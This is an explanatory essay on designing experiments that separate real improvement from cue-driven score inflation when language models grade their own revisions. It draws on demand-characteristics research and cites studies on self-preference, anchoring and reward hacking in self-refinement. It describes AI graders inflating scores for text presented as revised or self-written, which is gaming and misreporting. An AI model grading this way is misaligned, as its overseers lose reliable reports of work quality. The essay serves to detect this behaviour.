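Selection inflation occurs only when the scores are used to decide something, such as which version to keep or when to stop. It can therefore help explain the rise in the main translation loop of Xu, Zhu and colleagues, which kept only higher-scoring rewrites. It also affects a loop that stops at the first passing grade. With noise of 0.8 and a pass mark of 8, a notice that deserves a 7 has about a 49% chance of passing at least once in six gradings. People make the same selection by hand when they try several chats and report only the best result.

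Keeping the highest score can't explain the rise in GPT-3.5's essay scores in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, because that loop kept every revision. It also doesn't apply to the librarian's original chat if she reports both grades whatever they are. Noise could still give two equally good notices a 7 and a 9, but with a standard deviation of 0.8, the grade would rise by at least two points in only about 4% of chats. It would fall by that much just as often, so the average change across many chats would be zero.

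A loop that keeps every revision can still show a rise without improvement if it revises only drafts with low scores. Suppose all the librarian's notices are worth 7 and she asks for a rewrite only when the first grade is below 7. Those first grades will average about 6.4 and the second grades 7.0, a rise of 0.6 points with no improvement in the notices.

Xu, Yan and colleagues found the same effect in a model that had not changed. Qwen3-8B failed all 128 attempts at each of 25 competition mathematics problems. In another 128 attempts at each, it solved seven of the problems, each exactly once. A researcher who had trained the model between the two tests could easily have credited the training for those seven solutions.

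## An experiment that would separate quality from demand

Xu, Yan and colleagues knew that their model had not changed between the two tests. The equivalent for a revision loop is to keep the text the same and vary only whether somebody has asked for an improvement. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment with a model that scores its own work, although researchers have tried most of the parts it would need.

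*When LLMs Modify Themselves* comes closest to this experiment because it varied the request. Each of six models rewrote its own system prompt with an instruction to create a better version of itself, with an instruction to create a happier one, and with no goal. The model mattered more than the instruction. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 decided to stop in every run in all three settings, while GPT-4o did so in 11% of its runs.

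A blind audit then compared answers written under older and newer prompts from the runs that asked for a better version. It counted a preference only if it held when the answers swapped places. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the newer prompt's answer 7 times and the older one's once. GPT-5.1 preferred the newer one 3 times and the older one 8 times, so its blind judgments mostly went against changes it had adopted. But the prompts differed between settings and the audit covered only one setting, so the study can't show whether a request for improvement makes a model more lenient.

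*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) contains the other half of the design. One of its tests adds a note about refinement to an answer without changing the answer, but the test doesn't include a request to improve the work.

### Sixteen ways to grade a notice

Drug researchers faced the same problem decades ago. An ordinary placebo trial compares people who expect a drug and get it with people who expect it and don't, so it doesn't show what the drug does to someone who expects nothing. *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls* (Orne, 1969) describes an experiment that tested this. People took a stimulant, a sedative or a placebo. Some read a description of the stimulant's effects, some read about the sedative's, and some didn't know they had taken anything. The drugs' effects depended on what people knew.

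A revision loop needs four factors with two settings each, which makes 16 combinations.

| Factor | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The draft | The rewrite |
| Request | The user asks for another version | The user asks for a better version |
| History | The grader sees only the text | The grader also sees the draft, its score and the criticism |
| Presented author | Another writer, quoted by the user | The model, in its own message |

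The researcher should save every draft and rewrite before grading begins, because a request also changes what a model writes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that urging models to make an effort improved their output in all four of its writing tasks. Even when the only change was calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled", the "world-class" output won 61.2% of comparisons. Once the texts are saved, the request can affect only the grade. If the history is hidden from the grader, a single sentence can mention the request.

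Khullar and colleagues warn that tests with ready-made text often understate self-attribution bias. In the author setting, the model's own message should therefore contain text that the same model wrote, ideally in a replay of the original conversation. The experiment should add the conversation history piece by piece, which *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* did not do.

Crossing the factors is worth the trouble because it separates their effects. Chae and colleagues crossed the label on a selection of story elements with its real source. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged 4.92 or 4.91, depending on who had really made them, and those labelled as another model's averaged 4.50 or 4.48. The label changed the average by about 0.4 points and the source by at most 0.02. Comparing only correctly labelled selections would have mixed the two effects.

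Crossing also reveals whether a request works differently on different texts. Let S₀₀ be the draft's average score with no request for improvement and S₀₁ its score with one, and let S₁₀ and S₁₁ be the same for the rewrite. Then

interaction = (S₁₁ − S₁₀) − (S₀₁ − S₀₀)

A positive value means the request raises the rewrite's score more than the draft's, as would happen if the grader gave credit for visibly following it.

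Grading forty notices ten times in each of the 16 combinations would take 6,400 gradings. Popov paid about $36 for 10,944 gradings of short documents, so this experiment would be affordable, although prompts with a long history cost more. Forty different notices are more useful than one notice graded thousands of times, which would give a precise answer about only that notice. The researcher should also keep all the grades, including those of rewrites that did worse, because dropping any would bring back selection inflation.

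People who don't know which version is which should rate the drafts and rewrites on the same scale, with no rater seeing both versions of a notice, as in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. If a program can check the work, tests can replace the raters. Another model is a poor substitute for either. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models that received user feedback made relatively more content changes and fewer style changes, but the model that compared the answers favoured the style changes.

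### A rewrite that improves nothing

When the history is visible, the grader can see that a "revision" is identical to the draft and may fairly mark it down as a failed revision. Drug trials have a similar problem when patients work out from the lack of side effects that they are taking a placebo. Orne's answer is an "active placebo", which produces the drug's side effects without its benefit. The equivalent for a revision loop is a rewrite that looks different but is no better.

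Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that such rewrites are surprisingly hard to make. (A different Chen led the study of models' preference for their own answers.) They tested whether judges notice the changes that matter to one narrow question, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some of their edits, such as reordering clauses or changing the format, should have left the verdict unchanged. Others should have changed it, such as widening "in this basin" to "in all basins" or dropping the "may" from "may improve performance".

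Three people independently judged whether the second sentence in each of the 478 pairs claimed more than the first, without knowing which had been edited. Chen and colleagues kept a type of edit only if agreement reached 0.75. Changes of format, register and order passed, at 0.97 or more. Padding and elaboration, the two edits meant to make a sentence longer without changing its claim, failed. Early padding included phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but assert something new. A researcher who wants a longer notice of equal quality should therefore have people check that the quality is equal.

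The test produces two numbers for each judge:

S = the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same

R = the share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes

A judge that gives every claim the same verdict gets a perfect S of 1 and an R of 0, so stability alone doesn't make a judge good. Chen and colleagues compared seven judges at settings where each had an S of at least 0.90. The average S was 0.945, but the average R was only 0.319. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an R of 0.561. Removing a hedge changed the verdict only 21.0% of the time, which is a problem for a revision loop because a rewrite can easily become bolder without gaining any evidence.

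These figures concern one kind of fault, and judges may do better with a notice that has lost its dates. They also come from verdicts made by applying a threshold to a graded score, so a small change in the score could count as no change. Someone testing a revision loop can use the scores directly. Suppose outside raters take 2 points off a notice when its dates disappear and the blind grader takes off 1. In the earlier score equation, b is then about 0.5 for this kind of change, so the grader's score moves about half as much as the real quality. Without such a check, a flat blind score could mean either that quality didn't change or that the grader missed the change.

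### What would the model have guessed?

Orne proposed three ways of getting participants to help uncover demand characteristics. He called them quasi-controls because they test the procedure rather than the treatment.

The simplest method is to ask people afterwards what they thought the researcher hoped to find. People's guesses change during a session, so Orne sometimes wanted to stop different groups at different points and question each one, which required more participants. This is much easier with a model. The researcher can copy the conversation just before the second grade and ask the model in the copy what result the user expects. A reply of "a higher score" would show that the cue is easy to read, but not that it affected the grade.

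In the second method, which Orne called the non-experiment, people learn about the procedure without going through it and then produce the data they think they would have given. When his group tried this with sensory deprivation, the imagined results looked remarkably like real ones. A model could receive the draft, the 7, the criticism and the request, but not the rewrite, and predict the rewrite's score. If the predictions and the real grades both average 8.6, the model could have produced those grades without reading the new notice. The grades may still be honest, because clear criticism often leads to a better notice and 8.6 may be a good forecast of an honest grade. Swapping in a rewrite that improves nothing would help to distinguish the two explanations, because an honest grade should drop while a grade based on the cues should stay near the forecast.

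The third method uses simulators, people who pretend to have had the treatment without the experimenter knowing that they are pretending. In one hypnosis study, the experimenter left the room during a staged power failure. Five of six simulators kept up the act for half an hour because they had realised that the failure was part of the experiment. Orne's group then hid the clues that the failure was staged, such as a light that had stayed on, and repeated the study. This time five of six simulators dropped the act as soon as they were alone, so the staged failure was now convincing.

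A researcher could likewise tell one copy of a model that no revision took place and ask it to grade as if it believed one had. But a person pretending to be hypnotised is not in the same state as someone who is, whereas a model pretending to grade may be doing just what it does when it grades. Matching scores from the informed and uninformed copies would therefore mean less than matching behaviour does with people. The method is more useful for checking whether the fake revisions are convincing, because if a copy that knows about them can pick them out, the graders may have spotted them too.

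Orne insisted that quasi-controls can never prove that demand caused a result. They can show that demand could have caused it, but testing whether it did requires a comparison such as the crossed design.

### Pushing the score both ways

Instead of trying to remove demand, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, deliberately added more of it, in both directions. They told some participants that they expected people shown the instructions to give, invest or work more than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. If these hints are stronger than any cue already in the experiment, the answer people would have given without any demand lies between the two results. Writing a⁻ for the average answer after the low hint and a⁺ for the average after the high one,

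a⁻ ≤ natural answer ≤ a⁺

and for a change from situation 1 to situation 2,

a⁻₂ − a⁺₁ ≤ natural change ≤ a⁺₂ − a⁻₁

Across 11 tasks and about 19,000 participants, the two hints produced answers only 0.13 standard deviations apart on average. With blunter hints, which told participants "You will do us a favor if you" do more or less, the gap was 0.6. Even after allowing for the blunt hints, paying people still raised their effort by somewhere between 0.23 and 1.21 standard deviations.

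The librarian could add such hints to her request for a grade. In an invented example, the draft gets 6.8 with the low hint and 7.3 with the high one, and the rewrite gets 7.6 and 8.9. The rise without demand would then be between 0.3 points (7.6 − 7.3) and 2.1 points (8.9 − 6.8). That is above zero, but it could still include other effects of the context, such as credit for taking the grader's advice.

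The greatest risk with a model is that the hint works as an instruction. Orne warned that showing that people do what they are told "would prove little". *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) found that Gemma 3 tended to give research articles lower scores when prompted to, and that those scores agreed less well with the reference scores. If a model simply follows the hints, it might give every notice a 2 after one and a 10 after the other. The true rise would lie between the bounds, but they would be too far apart to show much about its size.

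De Quidt and colleagues point out that the bounds may also fail if the hint changes the natural answer itself. A model might take "we expect higher scores" as evidence that the scale is lenient, or that someone competent has already approved the notice, and an honest grader would use that information. Training against sycophancy could also make a model move its scores against the hint, as about 5% of people did in one experiment, while 65% moved with it. Grading each notice without a hint as well would expose some of these cases, because the unhinted score should fall between the two hinted scores. This is easier with a model than with a person, because a model can grade the same notice in three new conversations and remember none of them.

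### Dividing up a rise of 1.6 points

Suppose the experiment produces these invented averages for 40 notices, with every version and every grade included.

| Comparison | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Draft and rewrite, both graded in the conversation | +1.6 |
| Unchanged draft, before and after someone calls it revised | +0.8 |
| Draft and rewrite, both graded blind | +0.5 |
| Draft and rewrite, graded by outside raters on the same scale | +0.2 |

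Adding the last three figures makes no sense, even though their sum of 1.5 is close to 1.6, because any real improvement that the raters saw should already be part of the blind gain.

A two-by-two table helps organize the model's scores. Suppose the draft scores 7.0 both in the conversation and when scored blind, and that labeling the draft as revised gives the model the same cues as the conversation does.

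| | Graded blind | Graded as a revision |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Rewrite | 7.5 | 8.6 |

The rewrite scores 0.5 points higher than the draft with a blind grader and 0.8 points higher with one that believes it is reading a revision. The context adds 0.8 points to the draft's score and 1.1 to the rewrite's. The two smaller effects account for 1.3 points of the 1.6-point rise. The remaining 0.3 is the interaction, which can't be attributed to the text or the context alone and could be credit for following advice. Splitting it evenly would attribute 0.65 points of the rise to the text and 0.95 to the context, but that split is a bookkeeping convention.

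The 0.3 difference could also come from missing cues, if the draft was labeled only "revised" while the conversation also contained the criticism and the old score. A ceiling on scores can hide an interaction in the other direction, because a rewrite that already scores 9.5 has little room to gain from its context.

The blind gain of 0.5 is how much higher the model rates the rewrite, while the raters' 0.2 is the best estimate of how much better the rewrite is. If tests with missing dates had shown that b is 0.5, a real gain of 0.2 should have added only 0.1 to the blind score, and the other 0.4 would need another explanation.

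If the raters' change varies from notice to notice with a standard deviation of 1.2, the average for 40 notices has a standard error of 0.19. The 95% interval around 0.2 then runs from about −0.2 to 0.6, so the rewrites may be no better than the originals, or they may have improved as much as the model's blind scores indicate. The 1.1 points that disappear under blind grading could be estimated much more precisely, because extra gradings from the model are easier to collect than extra raters are to recruit.

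### The version for an afternoon

Somebody who runs such a loop can do without most of this. Twenty pairs of drafts and rewrites are enough to start with, as long as the person picks them without looking at their scores and includes rewrites that the loop rejected. The same model then grades four texts from each pair, each in a new conversation with the usual rubric:

- the draft
- the rewrite
- the draft, with a sentence saying that it is a revision written after a user asked for improvements
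- the rewrite with one essential fact deleted, such as the closing dates

Grading each text five times takes 400 gradings, which would cost a little over a dollar at the average price Popov paid. One grade per text isn't enough, because models tend to reuse a few scores. In Popov's first study, three values (3.5, 4.5 and 5.8) made up 76% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's grades, so a small bias shows up as an occasional jump of a point or more. If the noise in single grades has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, grading both texts in each of 20 pairs five times reduces the random grading error in the average difference to about 0.11 points.

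The first result to check is whether deleting the fact lowered the score. If it didn't, the grader can't measure progress on this kind of work, and the other comparisons hardly matter. If adding the sentence about a revision raises the draft's score, the loop should stop showing the grader that information.

Even if the scores still rise under blind grading, a person needs to check the work. Someone who hasn't seen the scores can read the 20 pairs in random order, without knowing which version is newer, and choose the better one each time. For short notices, this takes less than an hour. If the reader chose at random, the rewrite would win 15 or more of the 20 comparisons only about 2% of the time.
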